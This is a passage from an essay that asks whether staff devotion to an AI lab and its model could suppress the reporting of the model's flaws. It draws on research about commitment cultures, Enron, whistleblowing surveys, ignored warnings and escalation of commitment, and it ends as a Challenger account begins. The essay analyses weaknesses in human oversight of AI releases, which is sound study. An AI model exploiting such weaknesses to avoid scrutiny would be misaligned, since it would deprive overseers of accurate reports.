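Peer pressure could help or hurt oversight. If a team of testers agreed that everyone must write up every odd result, its members would soon criticise a colleague who ignored one. But if the team prided itself on never delaying a launch, they would criticise the person who reported the odd result. Reverence for a model could spread in the same way, without leaders requiring it, if colleagues came to treat doubts about the model as bad form.

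### How committed companies fare

If commitment stopped companies from hearing bad news, committed companies might fail more often. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s until 2001. The researchers asked each founder what kind of organisation they had originally wanted, then sorted the answers into "blueprints" by how the firm was meant to keep employees attached, select them and control their work. A firm with the "commitment" blueprint was meant to attach employees through love, select them for cultural fit and control their work through peer pressure. The much more common "engineering" blueprint also relied on peers for control, but it attached employees through interesting work and selected them for skills.

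In *Organizational Identities and the Hazard of Change* (2006), Hannan, Baron and their colleagues report that 11 of 156 founders had a commitment blueprint and 49 had an engineering one. None of the commitment firms failed, compared with 28 of 154 firms in the whole sample. They also went public at more than three times the rate of engineering firms. After going public, their market value grew no faster than that of engineering firms, and firms built around star employees did best.

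Eleven is a small number of firms, and if every company in the sample had run the same risk of failure, a random eleven would all have survived about one time in ten. Burton and O'Reilly give the finding some support. In their study of high-technology start-ups, high-commitment practices and leaders' professed values were both associated with more stock-market listings and fewer failures, and each tended to increase the other's benefit.

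None of these researchers measured dissent. A start-up might survive because its staff warn the founders in time, or because everyone works through the night without asking questions. Commercial survival doesn't measure safety either, since a lab could prosper for years while releasing models it should have held back. The Stanford results do rule out a crude version of the worry, that devotion stops staff from noticing that their company is failing.

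Firms that abandoned their founder's blueprint, whichever it was, had about three times the risk of failure, so leaders of a fast-growing lab have a business reason to resist changes to its culture. Growth still puts pressure on that culture. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that commitment firms work like a close-knit family and that tension comes when the company gets larger. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees by February 2026.

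In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), Jesper Sørensen studied public companies from a wide range of industries. Firms with strong cultures performed more consistently than their competitors in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. He argued that people who agree on what matters get very good at improving what they already do, but are slower to see that conditions have changed.

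Frontier AI is extremely volatile, so a lab shouldn't expect its culture to make it reliable. But Sørensen measured financial results, and his findings don't mean that strong cultures do worse than weak ones when conditions change. Chatman, O'Reilly and two colleagues later found that in high-technology firms, widely shared norms were associated with better financial results if the firm also highly valued adaptability. As with Barker's teams, the content of the norm seems to matter as much as its strength.

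### Why loyal people stay

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why loyalty can push people in opposite directions. A member who sees an organisation going wrong can leave ("exit") or object in the hope of changing it ("voice"). People with no attachment tend to leave, and often the ones who care most about quality go first. Loyalty keeps members from leaving for a while, and because they care what happens, they are likely to speak up, which helps oversight.

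Employees' objections carry more force if they might leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. By objecting and threatening to leave, the staff had overruled the body that was supposed to be able to stop the company. They may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, but they were also about to sell shares at a very high valuation.

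Hirschman also considered organisations that are hard to join, drawing on an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, which Twaddle describes too. Volunteers joined a discussion group that turned out to be very dull, and those who had been through a severe and embarrassing initiation rated it as more attractive than did those who had got in easily. Hirschman inferred that people who go through a lot to join an organisation will be slow to admit that it is getting worse. He thought that once they couldn't deny it, they would fight harder than others to put it right. If so, staff at a lab that is very hard to get into should be slow to complain, but more forceful than others when they do.

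Hirschman's most troubling argument concerns organisations whose mistakes harm everybody. A customer can escape a declining shop by going elsewhere, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war. Hirschman thought that such officials could always find a reason to stay, because things might be worse without them, and that the reason would seem stronger as the situation got worse. He had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in office. Someone at an AI lab who fears a catastrophe can reason the same way. They may be right that things would be worse without them, but they will find it hard to name a point at which they would leave.

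### Enron

*Charismatic Leadership and Corporate Cultism at Enron* (Tourish and Vatcha, 2005) makes the strongest case that commitment can suppress dissent. It argues that Enron, a Houston energy-trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships, resembled a cult. Its leaders, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, encouraged admiration and preached a grand vision of the company's future. Recruits went through gruelling interviews and were then constantly told they were the best in the world. Twice a year, committees ranked all the staff, and those in the bottom 15% or so could expect to lose their jobs unless they improved. Colleagues' opinions counted in the ranking, so it was risky to be known as a troublemaker.

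Much of this account depends on books and testimony that appeared after the collapse, when everyone knew what to look for. Before it, *Fortune* had named Enron America's most innovative company six years running, and admirers had credited the same hiring and ranking practices. General Electric also ranked its staff and dismissed the weakest for years without a similar collapse. Tourish and Vatcha studied only Enron, but to show that its culture caused the disaster, they would need to compare it with similar companies that stayed honest.

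Some of the evidence predates the collapse, however, so hindsight can't have coloured it. In 1999 Vince Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, objected to a deal with a partnership controlled by the finance chief. Skilling moved the group out of the risk department. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, warned Lay in writing that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days an outside lawyer was advising Enron on the risks of dismissing her.

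People at Enron noticed the problem, and some reported it to the top. Oversight failed because those in charge did not want to act. Fear and money explain their inaction at least as well as devotion does, since executives were making fortunes and critics could lose their jobs. Belief may explain why many other employees noticed nothing. Staff had more than half of their retirement savings in Enron shares, which few would have chosen if they had suspected fraud. But not all of this was by choice, because Enron paid its own contributions in shares and restricted when staff could sell them.

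### Commitment practices at Anthropic

Some of Kanter's mechanisms have mild equivalents at Anthropic, starting with the job interview. In August 2026 Axios' *Scoop* reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers choose from suggested questions, so others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they have faced. Two former employees said the stock question was added later, and posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it by 2025.

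Anthropic's interview question about worthless shares could strengthen oversight, because employees who have accepted in advance that their shares might become worthless have less reason to resist a delay. But in the communes that Sosis and Bressler studied, members proved their commitment by giving something up publicly, year after year. An applicant to Anthropic only has to give the right answer once, and Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some people pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy with worthless stock, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If other applicants read that post, the question will select for people who can guess what Anthropic wants to hear.

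It also tests only whether an employee would go along with the company's decision to stop. Critical oversight more often needs an employee who wants to stop when the company has decided to go on. The question about a moral quandary comes closer to testing that, depending on whether interviewers prefer people who defied an employer or people who found a way to live with the situation.

Pay fits Kanter's scheme poorly. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers, but salaries are high enough that few employees can feel they are making a sacrifice. Equity looks more like investment, since employees who leave usually forfeit shares they haven't yet earned. Once they own shares in a listed company and are free to sell them, they have less financial reason to stay. A nineteenth-century communard who had signed over the family farm couldn't sell their stake. Anthropic's stock-market listing may therefore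 make it easier for long-serving staff to leave, and so give their objections more weight.

Communion is easier to find at Anthropic. Dario Amodei says he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). Every two weeks he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and a large part of the company attends. He also answers employees' questions in a Slack channel. He says he avoids "corpo speak" and wants to acknowledge problems openly. He wants everyone to have faith that their colleagues are "working for the right reason".

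An engineer who trusts that senior leaders mean well will be more willing to bring them bad news, but also more likely to assume that they have already considered it. Leaders who are candid with staff also don't necessarily change course when staff object. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, which some critics think can make employees more guarded.

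Hiring from one social circle is the practice closest to what Coser described. Anthropic's founders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had worked together at OpenAI. Many early staff and investors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the risks of AI very seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's main funders, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the same funder, joined later that year. For people in this circle, a quarrel at work could also be a quarrel with friends and possible future employers. But people in the circle have argued for years about whether anyone should work at an AI lab, so a member who objected to a release would not be the only critic. The circle is also much too small to have supplied most of Anthropic's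 staff of thousands.

If staff came to see Claude as the mission's main achievement, doubting the model would feel like doubting the mission. These practices could then discourage criticism of Claude, even though none of them requires anyone to admire it.

### Argument as part of the culture

Anthropic's defenders can answer that its staff are also committed to open argument. Amodei invites questions, and the company pays people to attack its own models. If O'Reilly and Chatman are right that a strong culture can enforce almost any norm, it can enforce a norm of disagreeing.

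Hirschman described how an organisation can permit dissent and still discount it. In Lyndon Johnson's administration, senior officials who doubted the Vietnam War were allowed to say so, and colleagues came to expect it of them. The doubters felt that they had done their duty and the others felt that they had listened, but the objections were easy to discount because everyone knew them beforehand. An AI lab could treat its safety staff in the same way, so how often they change a decision would be a much more useful measure than how often they speak up.

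Another reply is that Anthropic's staff include people willing to quit over their objections. In the comments on Mikhail's essay criticising Anthropic, a reader named Lucie suggested that staff might be hearing persuasive internal explanations for decisions that look to outsiders like a retreat from the mission. Mikhail said this wasn't his own argument. Another commenter found it extremely implausible that leaders were deceiving staff in any coordinated way, because the company is "peppered with the kinds of people who have quit OpenAI in protest". The best-known recent example is Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems.

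The fact that people gave up a job on principle is good evidence against a conspiracy, because it shows they will make sacrifices to object, which no interview question can establish. It is weaker evidence against honest error, which the same commenter thought was the likelier danger. Leaders might hold biased beliefs about what is best for the mission, or describe events in their own favour without feeling that they are lying. The people who left OpenAI because they shared those beliefs are not well placed to notice the bias.

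An OpenAI researcher who lost faith in the company could move to Anthropic and continue the same work among people who agreed with them. Someone who then loses faith in Anthropic has no comparable lab to join, and would have to admit that the sacrifice they made in leaving OpenAI had not achieved what they hoped. Some will stay and argue harder for that reason, and others will be slow to see that anything is wrong. A researcher may also leave the AI race altogether, as Jacob Coxon did.

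## Does strong identification make people report less?

The histories of communes and of Enron suggest how devotion might silence people, but not how often it does. Psychologists and management researchers have tried to measure this with surveys and experiments. Many study organisational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their organisation, so that its successes and failures feel like their own. Others study loyalty as a moral value, or awe of a leader. Some results link these attitudes to less reporting and others to more, and most of the effects are modest.

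### Loyalty against fairness

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argued in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* that a would-be whistleblower must choose between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which favours one's own side. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

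They first asked 83 people whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, and how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, from stealing $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness first were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

To test whether the values themselves made the difference, the researchers had 142 people write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness writers averaged 4.98 and the loyalty writers 4.47, a gap of about half a standard deviation. In a repeat with 151 people that disguised the link between the two tasks, the gap shrank to 0.36 of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen fairness writer would be more willing to report than a randomly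 chosen loyalty writer about 60% of the time. Nobody wrote a neutral essay, so the experiments can't show whether writing about loyalty made people less willing to report or writing about fairness made them more willing.

Another 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw a sloppy piece of work supposedly done by the previous participant. Those who wrote about fairness were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to say that this person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. This is closer to real reporting, but the loyalty was to fellow workers. Someone devoted to the employer might have reported the sloppy worker out of loyalty.

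Closeness to the offender affected willingness to report more than the essays did. In the group of 83, average willingness fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative. The essays changed people's answers about friends and relatives but made no clear difference for strangers.

### What civil servants did

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, studied what people had done in real jobs, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. Among those who had seen it, 1,764 reported it to someone with the authority to act and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the others mentioned it only to friends, relatives or colleagues.

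Respondents also rated, from 1 to 4, how much certain worries would affect a decision to report, such as harming the agency's reputation, upsetting co-workers or seeming disloyal. Each extra point on this loyalty score went with 12% lower odds of having reported. This is a small effect. Among people who either reported or told nobody, 57% reported, and 12% lower odds would reduce that to about 54%. The result was barely statistically significant, and it weakened when the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

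The loyalty score also measures something narrower than devotion. An employee could score highly because they love the agency or because they fear being shunned by their coworkers. The survey item closest to high commitment was "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". People who agreed with it also tended to agree with statements about serving the public and standing up for others' rights, so the researchers combined all of these into one score for concern for others. Each extra point on that five-point score was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting. Dungan and colleagues admit that the sacrifice statement is ambiguous, but the result fits poorly with the idea that devoted employees keep quiet.

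Doubt had a clearer effect on reporting than loyalty did. People who would worry that they lacked proof or that the problem wasn't serious enough were less likely to have reported. Awe of a model could create these doubts. The statistical model estimates the effect of loyalty among people with equal doubts, so its estimate would leave out any silence that loyalty causes by creating doubt.

The survey has two other weaknesses as evidence about AI labs. People described their attitudes after they had reported or stayed silent, and may have adjusted them to justify what they did. And 60% of the cases involved waste, while only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety.

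### Saying and doing

People in the same survey also said how likely they would be to report wrongdoing in future. The loyalty score predicted their answers better than any of the other 13 factors, although it had barely predicted what people had actually done. Fear of reprisal also lowered people's stated willingness but had no detectable effect on their past behaviour. Fear probably still had some effect on whether people reported, since those who said they would need anonymity and protection had reported less often.

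Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran had found a similar gap in a 2005 meta-analysis of 26 samples and 18,781 people. Personal traits, the workplace and the nature of the wrongdoing all predicted intentions to report better than they predicted reporting. In a later experiment by the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange, an experimenter asked students to help recruit their peers for an obviously harmful study and gave them a chance to report it to a research committee. Only 9.4% did. When the researchers described the situation to other students, about 65% predicted that they would report it. Most experiments on loyalty measure intentions, so they may exaggerate loyalty's effect on what people do.

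### Doing wrong for the company's sake

Devotion could lead people to deceive others on their employer's behalf, as well as to keep quiet. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) asked employees in two field studies whether they would act unethically to benefit their employer, for example by hiding bad news about its products from customers. A lab employee who left a known fault out of a system card would be doing much the same.

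Among people who believed firmly in returning favours, those who identified strongly with their company were more willing to do such things. According to KSL's *Professor*, a Utah broadcaster's report on the research, believing in the company's mission did not seem to be enough to make someone do them. Umphress and Bingham (2011) suggested that both identification and a sense of being well treated could lead people to overlook the moral side of their actions.

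If this is right, a lab should worry about gratitude as well as belief. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has treated them well may feel they owe the company some discretion. However, the field studies relied on what employees said they would do, and people who would hide a product's faults have a reason not to admit it to a researcher.

### Awe of a leader

In 2008 the management researcher Jochen Menges watched Barack Obama speak to 200,000 people in Berlin. He expected joy, but the crowd looked "just frozen", he recalled in TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017). *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) tested whether followers hide their feelings from charismatic leaders.

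In one experiment, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched happy or sad film clips while a camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion. In another, students imagined presenting months of work to senior managers. Those whose imagined boss was charismatic reported hiding their feelings more, whether the managers welcomed the project or dropped it.

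Menges argues that hiding emotion takes mental effort, which leaves people less able to examine what a leader tells them. The University of Cambridge, where he worked, warned when it announced the research that charismatic leaders could lead employees to share less information with each other. But the experiments measured hidden emotion, and the link to weaker scrutiny is an inference from other research.

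Later experiments tested scrutiny directly but produced little clear evidence. In *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion*, Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2022) showed 100 people videos of trained actors giving a speech in a charismatic or a neutral style. Charisma made no detectable difference to whether viewers spotted false statements, although those who saw the charismatic style later recognised fewer of the points made. With so few participants, the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Mechanical Turk experiment on sloppy work, so it does not rule out a modest loss of vigilance.

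A larger experiment gave some evidence of the opposite. Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of charismatic leadership on followers' attentional processes*, had 1,729 people read a leader's messages about climate change, some of which contradicted the leader's earlier views. People spent longer on the messages if the leader was charismatic, and one version of the analysis suggested that they spent especially long on the contradictory ones. They may have been reading more critically, or working out how to excuse the leader. Most of the researchers' predictions failed, so both explanations are tentative.

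Awe of a leader may well make people more guarded, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes them worse at noticing mistakes.

### Bad news on software projects

People also keep quiet about problems in projects that nobody reveres. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on unwelcome news the "mum effect", and information systems researchers have used it to explain why failing software projects go on for so long. One of their standard examples is CONFIRM, a travel-reservation system that its backers abandoned in 1992. According to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), several team members knew about serious technical problems but did not tell senior managers in time.

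Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) studied this reluctance in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, using an experiment about a troubled project. They varied how much harm silence would cause and whether somebody had behaved wrongly. They treat reporting as a series of decisions in which a person decides first that the problem ought to be reported, then that reporting it is their own responsibility, and finally that they are willing to do it.

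Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. Again, participants who thought the bad news ought to come out felt more responsible for reporting it, but only to someone inside the organisation. Unlike in the original experiment, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command. Wrongdoing made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The replication gives some reason to doubt that an engineer with a strong sense of duty will necessarily take a problem to their manager.

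Park's own experiments, which also used invented projects, showed that some circumstances, such as being short of time, made participants more inclined to report. In a further experiment, *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), Park and his supervisor, Mark Keil, studied what they call a climate of silence, a shared belief among employees that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Company policies, managers' habits and demographic differences between staff and senior managers all contributed to this climate, which made participants less willing to report.

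Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee a response either. Auditors of software projects have told researchers that the people in charge sometimes ignore their warnings, a problem known as the "deaf effect". If a lab released a model despite a tester's warning, the deaf effect could explain the decision even if nobody revered the model.

### When strong members object

The psychologist Dominic Packer developed the main argument that committed people make better critics. In his normative conflict model, some members break with a group's norms because they have stopped caring and are drifting away, while others do so because they care a great deal and want the group to change. Packer predicts that people who identify strongly with a group will usually conform, but will dissent when they think a norm is harming it. Hirschman expected something similar of loyal members, but Packer is more specific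 about when they will speak up.

Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the model in four studies published in 2010. When they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In two experiments, participants thought about how a norm could harm either the group or individual members. Strong identifiers became willing to dissent only when they had thought about harm to the group. *Avoiding groupthink* (2009), an earlier study from Packer's Group Processes Lab, found that weakly identified members kept quiet about collective problems while strongly identified members objected.

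In *Loyal rebels?* (2017), Dahling and Gutworth applied the model to the workplace by studying constructive deviance, which is when employees break rules to help the organisation. Working adults who identified strongly with their employer did this more, but only if they were very uncomfortable with the gap between how the organisation behaved and how they thought it should.

Strong identification seems to make people act more forcefully on their view of a problem, whatever that view is. A committed tester who thinks a flaw in Claude threatens Anthropic's mission should be among the first to object. But if the same tester admires Claude so much that the flaw looks trivial, they will feel no conflict and have no reason to object.

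*Redefining Loyalty* (2026), a study of political dissenters, notes that groups often treat members who challenge their norms as traitors, even if they are acting out of commitment. The harshest reactions can come from people who took part in the behaviour being criticised, according to a review by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015). At a lab, these people would include colleagues who had already approved the model.

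### What decides between silence and voice

Whom people tell explains much of the conflict between these findings. A loyal employee can warn a manager without embarrassing the company, which is harder to do when warning a journalist. Dungan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who reported outside their organisation were less committed to it. In their own survey of civil servants, though, loyalty scores didn't predict whether people reported inside or outside. People were more likely to keep their reports inside if they thought their agency was fair and had taught them how to report. Of the 1,764 whistleblowers, 1,405 never went outside. If AI labs are similar, the public won't see most of the reports that matter, so a lack of public complaints is weak evidence that staff aren't speaking up.

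People also speak differently about their own group when outsiders are listening. In *On not airing our dirty laundry* (2014), Packer found that strong identifiers hold back criticism when their group is being compared with another. The May 2026 exchange, in which Anthropic employees answered roon's public criticism, was this kind of occasion. The employees might be much harsher about Claude in a meeting with colleagues, so their public replies are weak evidence of what happens there.

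For the same reason, staff may take a flaw more seriously if a colleague presents it as a danger to the company than if a rival uses it to attack the company. An engineer who says that a fault in Claude will hurt users and ruin the launch is appealing to everyone's loyalty, while a competitor who publishes the same fault gives staff a reason to defend the company. This defensiveness could harm a lab in a race, because rivals have a strong incentive to look for real faults.

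People may also disagree about which group deserves their loyalty. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) develop this idea, arguing that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties and that employers can make reporting easier by reminding staff of the larger groups they belong to. Many people at Anthropic say they joined to protect humanity from dangerous AI. That loyalty should make them more willing to report problems, unless they come to believe that whatever is good for Anthropic is good for humanity. Their loyalty to humanity would then no longer counteract their loyalty to the company.

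Finally, as with O'Reilly and Chatman's strong cultures, much depends on whether the group's norms favour criticism. In 2001, Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sezgin Cihangir showed that a group can easily acquire such a norm. They gave some small groups a task that encouraged agreement and others a task that encouraged critical debate. The groups then made an unrelated decision for which each member held different information, and those that had practised debating decided better. But like the frank talk in Kanter's communes, a team's criticism may not extend to the largest questions, such as whether Claude's moral judgement is any good.

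### Ten people who see the same flaw

A large team can make up for a lot of individual reluctance to report flaws, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose ten people at a lab notice the same flaw, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one person reports it is about 89%. If each person's chance of reporting falls to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%.

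Researchers have measured much smaller effects than a fall from 20% to 5%. In the survey of civil servants, each point of loyalty concern lowered the odds of reporting by 12%. If all ten people started with a 20% chance of reporting and moved from the bottom of that four-point scale to the top, someone would still report the flaw 79% of the time. Loyalty of that kind would make a report somewhat less likely, but it would not by itself stop a team from reporting flaws.

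The formula assumes, however, that each person decides independently. People who share a loyalty, read the same messages from their leaders and watch how colleagues react will often stay silent together. Suppose that the mood in the team is open half the time, when each person has a 35% chance of reporting, and closed the other half, when each has a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of the ten reports the flaw falls from 89% to 69%. An open mood raises that chance only to 99%, while a closed mood lowers it to 40%. In the extreme case, where all ten always make the same choice, the flaw is reported only 20% of the time.

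| How the ten people decide | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| Independently, 20% each | 89% |
| Independently, 5% each | 40% |
| 35% each in an open mood, 5% each in a closed mood, equally often | 69% |
| All make the same choice, with a 20% chance of reporting | 20% |

Hiring more people of the same sort helps less than it seems to. The chance that at least one of twenty people reports would be 99% if they decided independently, but only 82% if they shared the changing mood. If everyone always makes the same choice, adding ten more insiders doesn't change the chance of a report, while adding one outsider with an independent 20% chance of reporting raises it from 20% to 36%.

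Shared moods help when managers ignore a lone complaint. If managers act only when at least five of the ten people complain, independent people with a 20% chance each of complaining will persuade them about 3% of the time. The team with changing moods will do so about 12% of the time, because its members also tend to speak up together. So shared silence does the most damage in a lab that would take a single report seriously.

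All of this assumes that the ten people have seen the flaw. Reverence might instead make a strange answer look profound, which could keep all ten from noticing the flaw. A survey of people who knowingly stayed silent would not include them.

### From employers to models

These studies measure attachment to employers, colleagues and leaders. Apparently nobody has measured whether attachment to an AI model makes people less willing to report its faults, so applying these figures to Claude or GPT requires some guesswork.

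The effect of affection is the easiest to guess. People are less willing to report a friend than a stranger, so fondness for Claude could stop some staff from reporting its faults. But a report usually leads someone to fix the fault, so affection would probably discourage reporting mainly among staff who think retraining or withdrawing the model would harm it.

The closest evidence on awe comes from experiments with charismatic speakers, whom most participants only watched on video or imagined, whereas testers see a model's blunders every day. None of this research closely matches moral deference, because no experiment asked people to judge a fault after its source had argued that it was not one.

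Identification is the hardest to carry over, because an employee can identify with the company, the model or both. Someone who identifies with Anthropic has a reason to report a flaw in Claude, since a bad release would hurt the company, but someone who identifies with Claude may take the same report as personal criticism. A survey that measured only loyalty to the employer would not distinguish between these two people.

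## Why do believers fail to stop a dangerous project?

An organisation can be good at hearing about problems and still be bad at stopping projects. Once someone has reported a flaw, somebody else has to decide whether to stop, and that person has often already approved the project. Reporting a flaw takes an email and perhaps an awkward meeting, but stopping can mean losing a launch date, a contract or months of work, and the organisation looks foolish if the alarm turns out to be false.

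### Putting more money into a failure

The classic experiment on this is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company in decline. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and wrote a short justification. Others learned that somebody else had made the choice. All then saw five years of results showing the chosen division doing either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

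Students whose own choice of division had gone badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment, and thought people were spending more to prove that they had been right in the first place.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) ran the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, no matter who had chosen it. The study left out the written justification, which could matter because someone who has defended a choice in writing has more to retract. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, with a mixed outcome.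 *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes an experiment that is more relevant to reverence. In it, 142 business students and managers read a case about a new valve for lorries. Some decided whether to launch it, with their careers in the scenario at stake. Others only gave an opinion of its prospects, and a boss decided. Everyone then learned that the valve was selling badly because of a production fault that nobody could correct, and that the company would do better to sell the equipment. Of the 130 who had thought the launch worthwhile, 68 kept the valve.

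Having made the first decision had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for what people now believed about the valve. People continued because their early optimism led them to interpret the bad figures too favorably, even when the launch hadn't been their idea. But Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that responsibility for a decision biases how people judge later evidence, so pride probably plays some part too.

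If optimism is enough, a manager who joined Anthropic last month and had no part in training Claude could be as reluctant to stop a release as the people who trained it. Giving the decision to a newcomer would then help only if the newcomer expected less of the model. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation. But nobody in the valve experiment revered the valve, and ordinary commercial hope was enough to make half the participants carry on.

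### Warnings that managers ignore

The term "deaf effect" came from interviews with 42 computer systems auditors, whose warnings managers had often ignored. Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, describes an auditor who wrote many reports on a troubled project and took the matter as high as possible. The executives took the auditor to lunch, thanked the auditor for the work, and said they no longer needed the auditor. Another auditor had never seen a company stop a project because of an audit report. But an audit manager elsewhere got a project cancelled by taking the case to the board, and credited executives' existing trust in the audit team.

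The deaf effect can occur even when the warning comes from a chief executive. Keil cites Helga Drummond's history of Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's failed attempt to computerise the settlement of share trades. When the exchange's chief executive suggested they might have to stop, the other decision-makers were "terrified" and looked for any reason to carry on.

In three laboratory experiments and a case study, Cuellar (2009, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*) found that decision-makers tended to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they didn't find the messenger credible and thought the project unlikely to fail. An illusion of control and a highly political workplace both made this more common. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) found that people also ignored bad news from someone whose job didn't include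 reporting it.

Awe of a model could make failure seem unlikely, and managers who are fond of Claude may not trust the judgment of a colleague who dislikes it. But Anthropic's testers are employed to find faults, which should make managers more willing to listen to them.

### Two products that nobody could kill

Isabelle Royer (2003), in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, used documents and interviews to reconstruct two French industrial failures. The eyeglass lens maker Essilor thought it could combine glass and plastic in a light lens that resisted breaks and scratches. In 1979 its researchers made a trial lens in two days. The chief executive helped pick the managers, many of whom had worked together on Varilux, the company's great success. When the director of research and manufacturing asked whether the lens was viable, colleagues ignored him because he was always sceptical.

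Essilor expected to sell 40 million lenses a year by 1985. To keep to its schedule, it cut a durability test from two years to six months. The lens cost up to six times as much as an ordinary one, opticians struggled to fit it, and its layers separated. Essilor sold 20,000 in 1982 instead of the 200,000 it had planned. One member of the project recalled being in shock but still knowing that failure was impossible. The company gave up in 1990, after spending more than $50 million.

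Lafarge, a maker of building materials, spent seven years trying to turn gypsum crystals into an ingredient for paper, paint and plastics. Senior managers agreed to pay for a factory only if tests showed that the process worked and that customers would accept the product. The tests went badly, but the managers paid for the factory anyway. It opened in September 1990 with no product ready to make. A newly hired manager had raised doubts, but colleagues kept pointing out the manager's inexperience with industrial products. The manager stopped raising doubts and later resigned.

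Royer blames what she calls collective belief, in which somebody respected is certain of success and others want it for reasons of their own, such as saving jobs or improving the company's reputation. Two people at Lafarge admitted that they couldn't judge the product and had taken a colleague's word for it. People with doubts keep quiet because everyone else seems sure, and their silence makes the problem harder to see later, even for them. One Essilor manager began to doubt the lens after its launch, decided not to say so, and soon forgot the doubts.

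The belief in these projects was fairly close to reverence for a product. An Essilor manager called an early version of the lens beautiful, a dream come true. Lafarge's factory is also a warning about safety frameworks, because the company had set written conditions for going ahead and then didn't apply them. In both companies, the project ended only after managers left for unrelated reasons and a well-regarded successor, whom Royer calls an exit champion, looked at the figures afresh. By then there was also much more bad news, so the change of manager doesn't fully explain why the projects ended.

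### Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast was for a night well below freezing. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F, gas had got past some of them.

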